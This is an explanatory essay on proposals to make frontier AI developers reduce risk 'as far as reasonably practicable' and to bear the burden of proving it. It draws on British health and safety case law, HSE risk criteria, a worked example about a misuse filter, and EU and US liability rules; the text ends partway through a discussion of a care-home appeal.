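# Proposals to make frontier AI developers reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, and to prove that they have

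## What does it mean to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable?

British health and safety law obliges employers to reduce the risks their work creates "so far as is reasonably practicable". Roughly, an employer must keep adding precautions until the burden of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would add, and if prosecuted, the employer must prove that it did so. Several researchers, campaigners and legislators want similar rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

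Proposals of this kind can make two demands that are easy to confuse. They can set a standard for how much safety is enough, and they can require developers to prove that they have met it. A legislature can adopt either demand without the other. It could copy the British standard but leave a prosecutor to prove the breach, or it could make developers prove that their models meet a different test, such as a fixed limit on the chance of a catastrophe. This section is mostly about the standard.

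### From a mine roadway to the 1974 Act

The usual definition comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. A colliery timberman had died when a hidden defect caused part of the side of an underground road to fall. According to CASCAIDr's short case note, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the Coal Mines Act 1911 made the mine owner responsible for keeping the roof and sides of every such road secure. The owner could avoid civil liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to prevent the breach.

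Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it, and must show a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The Coal Board failed to show this. Its officials had never asked whether they could reasonably support this road, although more than half of the existing roads already had artificial supports. A duty holder (the person or company on whom a safety duty falls) that has never weighed a precaution will struggle to show that the sacrifice would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk.

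A second mining death, which the UK Supreme Court recounted in *Baker v Quantum* (2011), showed some of the test's limits. In *Marshall v Gotham Co Ltd*, which reached the House of Lords in 1954, a roof fell because of a rare geological flaw that nobody knew how to detect beforehand. The judges held that the owner did not have to prop every roof in the mine, although it could have. Lord Reid still started from the presumption that an employer must take a practicable precaution unless, in the whole circumstances, that would be unreasonable. But the danger was very rare, the expense was considerable, and the props would have given incomplete protection and a false sense of security. Lord Oaksey agreed that courts should judge what was necessary as of the moment just before the accident, without hindsight.

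The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* applied the phrase much more widely. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare of its employees. Section 3 extends the duty to other people whom the employer's business may affect. It is the closer model for AI, since most of the people a frontier model might harm do not work for its developer. Both duties are goal-setting, meaning that they specify the result and leave the duty holder to choose the means. Section 40 requires the accused to prove that they complied.

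Statutes tend to use the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), while risk specialists prefer "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, treats the two as interchangeable except in formal legal drafting, according to its guidance *ALARP "at a glance"*.

### How much disproportion is gross?

The test favours safety because HSE presumes that the duty holder will adopt a precaution, and excuses the duty holder only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE illustrates this with two extreme examples. A duty holder clearly would not have to spend £1 million to spare five staff from bruised knees, but would have to spend that much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

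Most cases are decided without calculation. Inspectors look for relevant good practice, meaning standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law, and a firm that prefers another method must show that it controls the risk at least as well. Where a technology is too new for good practice to exist, the duty holder follows whatever existing practice applies, asks what more it could do, and then compares risk with sacrifice from first principles. HSE tells its staff not to enforce a stricter control merely because a few organisations have adopted it. By the same approach, an AI developer that volunteered for an expensive safeguard would not automatically oblige its rivals to adopt it.

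When a formal comparison is necessary, both sides of the scale become money. Let C be the cost of the measure, B the value of the harm it should avert, and F the disproportion factor. The duty holder may refuse the measure only if

C > F × B.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is the special case in which F equals 1. If F is higher, the duty holder may have to spend more on a precaution than the estimated value of the harm it averts.

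Counting lives in B requires a conventional sum of money for each death prevented. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the regulator's main account of how it reaches decisions, used about £1 million, at 2001 prices. The figure reflects what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, and HSE insists that it is not the value of a life. If an average person would pay about £10 to cut their risk of death by one in 100,000, then 100,000 such people would together pay £1 million, and one fewer of them would be likely to die.

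C includes installation, running costs, maintenance and any output lost as a direct result of the measure, minus any savings the measure actually brings. It does not depend on whether the duty holder can afford the measure. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's nuclear safety regulator, likewise holds every duty holder to one standard, whatever its size or resources. Under such a rule, a struggling AI start-up could not use a lack of money as an excuse, and a very rich developer would not owe extra precautions because of its wealth alone, though it might owe them because its models were more dangerous.

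No one has set a fixed value for F. HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors make a cost grossly disproportionate, and HSE offers no algorithm of its own. Its nuclear inspectors used rules of thumb from HSE's evidence to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones before they counted as grossly disproportionate. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of hazardous installations, also says that the disproportion must always be gross but doesn't define "gross".

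Whether the disproportion must be gross is still disputed. *Baker v Quantum* concerned textile workers' hearing and a similar duty in the Factories Act 1961. In 2009 the Court of Appeal found for the worker. According to Old Square Chambers' *Baker v. Quantum* (2009), a note from the claimants' side, the court held that an employer must show a disproportion substantial enough to count as gross. The Supreme Court overturned the ruling two years later, and Lord Mance called the demand for a substantial disproportion an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* read the judgment as requiring a disproportion, though not a gross one. But Lord Mance had already decided the point about safety on other grounds, so his remark was not essential to the result. HSE's guidance still applies the gross disproportion test.

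In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the Prime Minister had set up, recommended replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the level of risk. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, welcomed the proposal and acknowledged that his law firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed substantively the same test. In March 2026 the government accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations, though Minhinick, in *Building our nuclear nation*, points out that it will not carry out every one as drafted. The government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, which suggests that the phrase will survive in some form. World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations* gives the end of 2027 as the target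 for the whole package, if Parliament's timetable allows. Anyone who wants to apply the British standard to AI therefore has to specify how far a safety measure's cost must exceed its benefit before a developer may reject it.

### The three bands

HSE uses a framework to decide whether an activity is too dangerous to allow, because comparing cost with benefit cannot settle that question. It first published the framework for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended it to other hazards. HSE divides risk into three bands and gives figures for the risk of death.

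| Band | Chance of death per person per year | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | The activity stops unless changes bring the risk down, save in exceptional cases |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in 1,000,000 | The duty holder keeps the risk ALARP and reviews it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | HSE does not usually press for more, but the duty to take reasonably practicable measures remains |

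The top line marks the highest tolerable level of risk. Above it, the expense of reducing the risk normally doesn't justify continuing the activity. "Tolerable", in the middle band, means that society will live with the risk for the sake of the benefits, provided someone is controlling it properly, though not everyone exposed would necessarily agree to it.

HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that such criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit other accidents, such as a burst dam or a crowd crush. They would be a poor fit for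 an AI model that people use worldwide for thousands of purposes.

All these figures are policy, which HSE describes as guidelines to be used with common sense. Sections 2 and 3 of the Act contain no numbers. HSE concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the ceiling for workers, so in practice the pressure on builders to reduce risk came from the ALARP duty. An AI bill that borrowed only the words "reasonably practicable" would therefore set no upper limit on risk. A developer could comply while running a very large risk, as long as every remaining precaution would cost grossly more than the risk reduction justified. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats ALARP and numerical thresholds as separate criteria for accepting a risk.

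### Where a developer would show it

In several dangerous industries, including nuclear power, an operator writes a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, apply the idea to organisations that design and train complete frontier systems, but not to firms that build products on top of them. In their account, a safety case has objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which the case holds. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

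Their sketch for a current model sets a numerical objective: the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below one in ten million. They argue that the model meets this objective because it lacks the capabilities to do such harm. That would show that the risk is below the chosen limit. To show that the risk is also ALARP, the developer would need to list the safeguards it considered and left out, and explain why the burden of each would have been grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

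A safety case is a natural place for that argument because it already contains the evidence about the risk and the existing controls. HSE can require this for certain hazards, and its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* covers such demonstrations under the rules for major accident hazards. Operators often need to show only that they follow good practice. Frontier AI has much less established good practice, and Buhl and colleagues describe the methods for writing AI safety cases as early-stage. They also report the objection that safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of how well safety cases work in any industry.

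### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer is about to release a model and could add one more filter to catch misuse, such as requests for help with an attack on a power grid. The filter would cost £20 million over the life of the model, including the business lost when it blocks legitimate requests by mistake. The disproportion factor is 3.

Suppose the filter would avert £2 million of expected harm. Three times that is £6 million, which is less than the £20 million cost, so the developer may refuse to install it. If the filter would avert £30 million, three times that is £90 million, so the developer must install it. The break-even benefit is £20 million divided by 3, or about £6.7 million. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis it would be £20 million, so the gross disproportion test requires a filter with a benefit between those two figures, while ordinary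 analysis would reject it. The choice of factor also matters. A factor of 10 lowers the break-even benefit to £2 million, and a factor of 2 raises it to £10 million.

The hard part is finding B, because someone has to tell whether the filter lowers the chance of the attack by 2 in 10,000 or by 30 in 10,000. If the attack would do £10 billion of damage, the filter is worth £2 million in the first case and £30 million in the second.

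In some uses of AI, developers can measure the risk and weigh it against the cost of reducing it. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), written partly by HSE staff, works through the case of an image classifier that looks for flaws in X-rays of welds. The researchers counted its mistakes on 246 test images with known answers, and found that it passed 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 porous welds as sound. They put prices on inspections (£350 for each manual inspection), repairs and failures, allowed for uncertainty in the error rates and failure costs, and compared manual, automatic and mixed inspection in pounds per image. A developer worried about a catastrophe that has never happened has no comparable set of known answers. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues judged estimates of frontier AI risk to be still highly unreliable, and advised companies to use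 the estimates to inform decisions but not to determine them.

When inputs are uncertain, HSE recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which the duty holder varies the assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes. HSE thinks this is particularly important when the duty holder is using the figures to argue against a precaution. Here the conclusion does change if the evidence fits any benefit from £2 million to £30 million, because the filter is optional at the low end of that range and compulsory at the high end. Neither side can then prove its case, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer loses if it must prove that the filter was not reasonably practicable, and wins if a prosecutor must prove that it was.

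## What kinds of burden of proof are there, and when do they change the result?

The legal burden, also called the persuasive burden, is the obligation to prove a disputed point or lose on it. The evidential burden is much lighter. A party meets it by producing enough evidence that the court must consider the point, and the other side must then disprove that point.

According to *Proving the offence*, HSE's guidance for inspectors who prepare prosecutions, the judge decides during the trial whether a party has met an evidential burden, and the magistrates or jury decide at the end whether it has met the legal burden. Lord Bingham, then the senior judge in the House of Lords, held that an evidential burden is not really a burden of proof (quoted in the blog post *Evidential or legal burdens on the defence*, 2004).

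The standard of proof is how convinced the court must be. A prosecutor must make the court sure of guilt. An accused person who has a legal burden need only show that the point is more likely than not, which is also the standard for a claimant in a civil case. English judges do not tell juries what percentage counts as "sure". *Are you sure?*, by McKeown, Keane and Stares, reports a survey that found a serious risk of jurors taking "sure" to mean "absolutely certain".

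### The presumption of innocence

In an English criminal trial, the prosecutor normally has the legal burden. The best-known authority is the House of Lords' *Woolmington v. DPP* (1935). Reginald Woolmington had taken a sawn-off gun to the house where his estranged wife was living. He said he meant to frighten her by threatening to kill himself, and that the gun went off by accident. The trial judge told the jury that once the prosecutor had proved that Woolmington killed her, Woolmington had to show that it was an accident or something less than murder. The jury convicted him.

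The Lords quashed the conviction. Viscount Sankey called the prosecution's duty to prove guilt the "golden thread" of English criminal law, and held that an accused person need only raise a reasonable doubt. He allowed exceptions for insanity and for statutes that require the accused to prove something. Such a requirement is called a reverse burden, and section 40 of the 1974 Act contains one.

Since the Human Rights Act 1998 took effect, clear statutory words have not been enough to secure a reverse burden. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees the presumption of innocence, and the courts check each reverse burden against it. In the Court of Appeal's *Williams v R* (2012), the judges worked through four questions:

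1. Does the statute, on an ordinary reading, impose a legal burden on the accused?
2. If so, does that encroach on the presumption of innocence?
3. If it does, is the encroachment necessary and proportionate?
4. If it is not, can the court "read down" the provision, so that it imposes only an evidential burden?

Section 3 of the Human Rights Act requires courts to interpret legislation compatibly with Convention rights so far as possible, which allows them to read down a burden of proof. The words of the statute stay the same, but an accused who must "prove" a defence then only has to produce enough evidence to raise it.

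The House of Lords took that course in *R v Lambert* (2001), which concerned a defence in the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. Lord Steyn worried that a jury that followed its instructions might convict someone while unsure of their guilt. He also thought that little should depend on whether Parliament had put a point in the definition of the crime or in a separate defence, since a drafter can usually do either. By that reasoning, merely moving "reasonably practicable" into a clause headed "defences" would not make a reverse burden in an AI bill safe from challenge. Glover (2006) explains in *Sheldrake, Regulatory Offences and Reverse Legal Burdens of Proof* that these remarks in *Lambert* were not strictly part of the decision, but that many later courts followed them.

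Three years later, in *Sheldrake v DPP*, the Lords decided two appeals together and reached opposite results. Sheldrake had been in charge of a car while over the alcohol limit. The statute excuses a driver who proves there was no likelihood of driving before sobering up. The Lords upheld this legal burden because unfit drivers kill and injure people and the driver is best placed to know whether he was likely to drive.

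The second appeal concerned membership of a banned terrorist organisation. The accused could escape conviction by proving, among other things, that he had taken no part in its activities while it was banned. A majority interpreted this as imposing only an evidential burden. The offence could catch people who had done nothing blameworthy, and a person who failed to prove the defence faced up to ten years in prison. The defence would also be very hard to prove, since terrorist organisations do not keep minutes that a former member could show to a court.

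Lord Bingham declined to give a rule of thumb. Courts must look at the particular provision, including the accused's opportunity to rebut the presumption, what is at stake, and how hard the prosecutor's task would be without it. A court can uphold a legal burden even when the maximum sentence is long. Williams also faced up to ten years, for possessing an imitation gun that could readily be converted to fire live rounds, and he had to prove that he neither knew nor had reason to suspect this. The Crown's own forensic expert had not suspected it until he took the gun apart. The Court of Appeal upheld the legal burden because such guns are dangerous and owners know how they got them, while a prosecutor would struggle to disprove a claim of ignorance. In *Shepherd v The Information Commissioner*, a 2019 case about a man who had circulated confidential reports, the Court of Appeal held that a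 defence in data protection law imposed only an evidential burden.

It is therefore hard to predict how the courts would treat a new reverse burden. Glover proposes a simpler approach, in which courts would normally accept a reverse burden if the accused had chosen to engage in a lawful activity that seriously endangers public health or safety. That could well cover frontier AI development, but the Lords did not adopt such a presumption in *Sheldrake*.

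### The misuse filter under each rule

The filter in the earlier example was reasonably practicable if its expected benefit was at least about £6.7 million. Suppose the prosecutor has proved every other part of the offence and the court, after hearing all the evidence, thinks it 60% likely that the benefit was that large. The 60% is the court's confidence, not the chance of an attack. Real courts don't state their confidence as a percentage, but doing so makes the effect of each rule easier to see.

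If the prosecutor has the legal burden, the court acquits, because 60% is well short of sure. The court also acquits if the developer has an evidential burden and meets it, for instance with test results suggesting that the filter would have stopped few attacks. The prosecutor must then make the court sure that the filter was reasonably practicable, and has not done so. If the developer had offered only a bare assertion, or no evidence at all, the court would have treated it as proved that the filter was reasonably practicable.

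A developer with a reverse legal burden must show that the filter was probably not reasonably practicable. The court thinks there is only a 40% chance that it was not, so it convicts. In a civil claim under a similar duty, a claimant who must prove that the filter was reasonably practicable wins, because the court thinks there is a 60% chance that it was, which is more likely than not.

| Who must prove what | 60% likely that the filter was reasonably practicable | 50% | 40% |
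|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor must make the court sure that it was | Acquittal | Acquittal | Acquittal |
| Developer has met an evidential burden, so prosecutor must make the court sure that it was | Acquittal | Acquittal | Acquittal |
| Developer must prove on balance that it was not | Conviction | Conviction | Acquittal |
| Civil claimant must prove on balance that it was | Claimant wins | Developer wins | Developer wins |
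| Developer in a civil case must prove on balance that it was not | Claimant wins | Claimant wins | Developer wins |

At exactly 50%, neither side has shown that its version is more likely than not, so the side with the burden loses. The general pattern is easy to write down. Let p be the probability, in the court's view, that the filter was reasonably practicable, and let s be the probability that counts as sure. The court convicts

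- if p ≥ s, when the prosecutor has the legal burden
- if p ≥ 0.5, when the developer has it.

Reversing the burden therefore changes the verdict whenever p is at least 0.5 but less than s. If s were 0.95, that would be nearly half the range from 0 to 1. In a civil case, the claimant wins if p > 0.5 when the claimant has the burden, and if p ≥ 0.5 when the developer has it, so reversing the burden changes the result only when p is exactly 0.5.

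The effect is much larger in criminal cases because reversing the burden also changes the standard of proof. The prosecutor no longer has to make the court sure, and the developer only has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. In a civil case the standard is the same for both sides. A legislature could combine burden and standard differently, so a proposal to "reverse the burden" is incomplete unless it also states the standard. If an accused developer had to make the court sure that the filter was not reasonably practicable, the court would convict even if it put the chance that the filter was practicable at only 40%.

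This comparison is between cases with the same evidence, so it understates how much reversing the burden can matter in a civil claim. If the developer has the test results and cost estimates, a claimant with the burden may be unable to convince the court that its case is even close to 50% likely to be true. In *Edwards*, a civil claim, the Coal Board had the burden and lost.

The burden of proof also affects which records a developer wants to keep. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) warn that liability for negligence could discourage companies from investigating or documenting risks, because the records might later help claimants. A developer that had to prove its own case would have more reason to keep records, since it would probably lose without them.

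### Presumptions in EU product liability law

A legislature can help claimants without reversing the whole burden of proof. One way is to create a rebuttable presumption, which means the court treats a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. English courts, for example, presume that a properly addressed and posted letter arrived if it did not come back.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, uses presumptions in compensation claims by people harmed by defective products. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. As adopted, it covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

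The claimant must still first prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But Article 10 requires the court to presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court order, or if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The court must also presume a defect if there was an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.

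A further presumption applies in technically complex cases. If a claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or causal link, even after disclosure, but shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose the grid attack injured someone, who sues the developer under these rules. If the developer defies a court order to hand over its tests of the model, the court presumes that the model was defective, and the developer must prove that it was as safe as people were entitled to expect. Proving that it took reasonable care is not enough, because the directive does not require fault. The presumption matters most when the claimant has little other evidence.

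### Strict liability for catastrophes

Strict liability makes a person pay for harm they cause, however careful they were. American courts already apply it to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to extend the list. In July, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states to adopt that would add frontier AI development to the list by statute.

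The bill applies when a frontier model causes at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it controls such a model and has conducted or directed a training run above a computing threshold, provisionally 10²⁶ operations. If several developers contributed to the model, each is liable for the whole harm and can seek a contribution from the others. The bill also rules out the defence that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

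A successful attack on a power grid would probably qualify as disruption of critical infrastructure. Nobody would then have to prove anything about reasonable precautions, so it would not matter whether the court thought the filter was 60%, 40% or 1% likely to have been reasonably practicable. A developer that had installed the filter would still be liable if the attack succeeded with its model's help and the court found that the model had caused the harm.

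Causation would become one of the main points in dispute, and the claimant would have to prove it, which could be difficult. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that victims may never learn that an AI system was involved, and that under ordinary US law a criminal's unforeseeable misuse of a product can free its maker from liability. If a developer has released a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), the bill limits liability to reasonably foreseeable harm within five years of release.

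The institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues for strict liability partly on the ground that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when the relevant design and safety choices are hidden inside a few laboratories. A companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), instead makes liability depend on a defect and lists factors for deciding whether there is one.

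van der Merwe and colleagues see advantages in strict liability where negligence is hard to prove, but think it more likely than negligence liability to deter useful innovation. They also observe that no liability rule can extract more from a company than it is worth, which weakens the incentive to prevent the very largest disasters. One of the three, Ramakrishnan (2026), later argued that liability after the event is inadequate on its own for frontier AI and in some respects perverse, and called for regulation beforehand.

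### Satisfying a regulator

People who say that AI developers "must prove safety" often mean that a developer should have to satisfy a regulator before it trains or releases a model, as under a licensing system. They may not be thinking of these court rules at all. The developer would be an applicant and not accused of a crime, so the presumption of innocence would not apply. It would have to satisfy the regulator even if nobody had been harmed.

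An applicant that fails to satisfy the regulator does not get permission. It can then add the filter, produce better evidence or abandon the release. The statute determines how convinced the regulator must be, and of what. A regulator that can insist on a fixed limit on risk could refuse permission even if it thought there was only a 40% chance that the filter was reasonably practicable, because the test would not depend on the filter's cost. The same company can face both kinds of burden. British nuclear operators need a licence, and they can still be prosecuted under the 1974 Act, which reverses the burden of proof.

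## How does the reverse burden in section 40 of the UK Act work?

Section 40 applies when a prosecutor accuses someone of breaching a duty that extends only to what is reasonably practicable. It is then "for the accused to prove" that no further precaution was reasonably practicable (*Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40*, 1974). The same rule covers duties to do what is "practicable" or to use the "best practicable means". Later regulations extended it to major accident hazards, offshore installations and work with genetically modified organisms, so it already applies in some industries where a single accident could kill many people.

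Within months of the Act's passing, an MP asked the government to amend section 40 to put the burden of proof on the prosecutor. Harold Walker, answering for the Department of Employment, refused. According to Hansard (1975), the official record of Parliament, he said that the section was there to put "beyond doubt" where the burden of proof lay, and that defendants would already have considered which precautions were practicable, since their statutory duty required it. On that view, an employer that has done its duty already has its defence ready. The Coal Board in *Edwards* had no such defence because its officials had never considered which precautions were practicable.

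Employers already bore this burden in some civil claims before section 40 extended it to criminal charges, where the consequences of losing are more serious. As the UK Supreme Court recounted in *Baker*, a majority of the House of Lords held in *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan & Sons*, reported in 1968, that an employer sued under the Factories Act had to prove that it could not reasonably have made the workplace safe.

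### What the prosecutor must prove first

A death at Luton Airport in May 2009 illustrates the order of proof. After the 2007 attack on Glasgow Airport, Luton moved its drop-off zone away from the terminal, so passengers on foot had to cross an access road. A lorry killed a 79-year-old woman on the new crossing. HSE prosecuted the airport's operator and C-T Aviation, the small engineering firm that designed the layout, under section 3, and the jury convicted both.

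C-T Aviation appealed. In the Court of Appeal's *C-T Aviation Solutions Ltd v Regina (Health and Safety Executive)* (2015), the judges listed what the prosecutor must prove before an employer has to prove anything:

- There was a material risk to health or safety.
- The risk was to people outside the employer's workforce whom its business might affect.
- The risk was materially related to the way the employer ran that business.

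The prosecutor must prove all this to the criminal standard. The employer then has to show, on the balance of probabilities, that it took all reasonably practicable steps to remove or reduce the risk.

"Material" is a low threshold, but it excludes trivial, fanciful or merely hypothetical risks. *R v Porter* (2008) is a rare example of a prosecution that failed on this point. A pupil had died after falling from a step between two school playgrounds, and the Court of Appeal set aside the headmaster's conviction because there was no evidence that the school had exposed the child to a real risk. C-T Aviation argued similarly that crossing a road is an ordinary danger that society tolerates. The trial judge left the question to the jury, and the Court of Appeal held that he was right to.

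The prosecutor also does not have to prove that the accused caused an injury. The offence is exposing people to risk, so an employer can commit it without anyone getting hurt. The Luton lorry driver stood trial separately for causing death by careless driving, and the jury acquitted him.

An injury makes the prosecutor's task much easier. In *EGS Ltd, R. v* (2009), a nine-year-old boy leaned through the gap beside an electric gate and pressed the exit button on the far side of the pillar. The gate opened and crushed him to death. The trial judge stopped the main charge against the firm that had installed the electrical parts, partly because he thought the prosecutor could not show that the risk was foreseeable. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling. It held that there was a prima facie case, meaning one that could lead to a conviction unless the firm answered it, because a child could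 reach the button from outside and had died doing so.

Courts also let prosecutors rely on inference. In *Smith v Gatwick Airport Ltd* (2003), a passenger on an airport buggy put out her hand as a fire door swung towards her, and lost the skin of her finger. An inspector later found a bent screw protruding from the door. The magistrates' court dismissed the charge because nobody had shown why the door closed or that the screw was already sticking out. In the High Court, Mr Justice Harrison thought this defied common sense. He reasoned that the door should not have closed and the screw was the only plausible cause of the injury, and that these two facts together were sufficient evidence of exposure to risk.

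### Must the prosecutor name the missing precaution?

The House of Lords decided *R v Chargot* in December 2008. The case arose from a death in 2003, when a dumper truck tipped over on a construction site and buried its driver under a load of soil. There were no witnesses, and *R v Chargot*, a note on the case by the law firm CMS, reports that investigators found various shortcomings at the site but never established the precise cause of the accident. The defendants argued that the prosecutor had to identify and prove the particular acts and omissions that broke the law.

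The Lords disagreed. Lord Hope, whose speech the Court of Appeal quoted at length in *EGS*, held that sections 2 and 3 "describe a result which the employer must achieve or prevent". The prosecutor must prove that the employer failed to do so, and "the onus then passes to the defendant". Lord Brown added that the prosecutor need not allege and prove specific failures as if they were ingredients of the offence.

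Lord Hope said that when someone is injured at work, the injury itself is evidence that the employer breached its duty. When nobody has been injured, the prosecutor must identify the particular risk and prove how the employer breached its duty. LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd (t/a Contract Services) & Ors* (2008), a case note from an association of London criminal lawyers, gives the overriding test as whether the defendants had fair notice of the claim against them. Under a similar AI law, a prosecutor could therefore bring a fairly simple case after a disaster, but would have to do considerably more work against a developer whose dangerous model had not yet harmed anyone.

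This makes section 40 more demanding than the misuse-filter example suggests. The dispute in that example was about one filter, but the question under section 40 is whether it was reasonably practicable to do anything more. A developer would have to be ready to justify leaving out any other safeguard, including ones the prosecutor had not mentioned.

In practice, prosecutors usually do say which precautions were missing. At Luton they argued that the designers should have kept pedestrians and vehicles apart or, if that was not reasonably practicable, at least provided a wider crossing, give-way lines to hold lorries back, and guard rails without a large gap. Five expert witnesses supported their case. The accused therefore usually knows which precautions it has to answer for, even though the prosecutor does not have to prove that any of them was reasonably practicable.

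### Why the Court of Appeal upheld the burden in Davies

After the Human Rights Act took effect, Crown Court judges disagreed about whether section 40 was compatible with the presumption of innocence. CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions* describes a preliminary ruling that a defendant need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue. CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden* explains that the Court of Appeal settled the disagreement in *R v Davies* in December 2002.

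Davies ran a plant hire firm. A reversing JCB digger crushed one of his self-employed subcontractors to death, and the Crown prosecuted Davies under section 3. The trial judge told the jury that Davies had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it had not been reasonably practicable to do more to ensure safety while the digger was reversing. The jury convicted him.

On appeal, the judges held that the words "for the accused to prove" clearly created a legal burden. They also accepted that this burden encroached on the presumption of innocence, according to the summary of *Davies* in the Court of Appeal's *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021). The jurors could have convicted Davies even if they were unsure whether he could reasonably have done more, because he had to satisfy them that he could not. The state therefore had to show that the burden was justified, necessary and proportionate.

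To decide that, the court asked three questions. What must the prosecutor prove before the onus moves? Is the accused's point hard to prove, or does it concern facts that the accused knows or can easily find out? And what threat to society is the provision meant to combat? The court gave five reasons for upholding the burden:

1. The Act is regulatory, and its purpose is to protect people's health and safety. Duty holders have chosen to engage in work or commercial activity, probably for gain, and must be taken to have accepted the controls that come with it.
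2. The prosecutor must still prove that the accused owed the duty and that there was a breach of the safety standard, which under section 3 means exposure to risk.
3. The accused should not find the defence difficult to prove, because it will know the relevant facts.
4. If the accused only had to raise the issue, the trial would turn on what the enforcing authority said should have happened, and Parliament meant it to turn on what the accused did or ought to have done. In complicated cases, which may be the most serious, the accused might be the only one with the relevant expertise.
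5. The accused did not face imprisonment.

The prosecutor must still prove duty and breach. In a passage reproduced in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive*, an online case summary, the judges said that this proof "is not a formality", since there may be a real dispute about either, for example where the cause of an accident is unknown. *Chargot* and *EGS* later made the prosecutor's task easier than the passage implies, at least where someone has died. An unexplained accident can now be enough to require the accused to prove its defence.

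The House of Lords approved *Davies* in *Chargot*. Lord Hope thought the Court of Appeal had reached the right decision "essentially for the right reasons", although he had difficulty with one paragraph of its reasoning, particularly one sentence. He upheld the legal burden on the other grounds. By then Parliament had passed the Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008, which raised the penalties for individuals to include prison for these offences. This removed the fifth reason, but Lord Hope considered the burden still proportionate given the purpose of the 1974 Act.

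### The care-home challenge

In 2015 a nursing-home resident died of burns after scalding water ran into her bath while two carers were washing her. The prosecutor alleged that the bath's thermostatic valve was defective and of the wrong type, that nobody had serviced it, and that staff lacked adequate training. The company, AH Ltd, and one of its directors pleaded not guilty. Before the trial they asked the judge to rule on who had to prove reasonable practicability. Mrs Justice Thornton ruled for the prosecution, and the defendants sought permission to appeal.

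Their lawyers asked the court to interpret section 40 as imposing only an evidential burden, as the House of Lords had done with the drugs defence in *Lambert*. Jamas Hodivala, for the company, argued that reasonable practicability is an element of the offence, so the accused had to disprove part of the crime itself. He said Parliament could have created an absolute duty to ensure safety, with reasonable practicability as a defence, but had instead made it a crime to breach a duty already limited to what was reasonably practicable. *Davies* supports this reading in that the court described the offence as breach of a "qualified duty", though it went on to call reasonable practicability a defence.

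Hodivala also disputed the idea that people charged with "regulatory" offences deserve less protection than those charged with "truly criminal" ones. He called the distinction arbitrary and cited the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales and had described the distinction in 2010 as "familiar but misleading". If he is right, the court's first reason in *Davies* is somewhat weaker, though duty holders still choose to enter a regulated business.

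He argued on practical grounds that prosecutors no longer need the reverse burden. HSE has wide powers of investigation, which had produced a large volume of material in this case. Both sides routinely call expert witnesses on what was reasonably practicable, and since 1994 juries have been able to draw adverse inferences from a defendant's silence. He also pointed out that prosecutors must prove every element of dangerous driving, even though road accidents injured 160,597 people in 2018.

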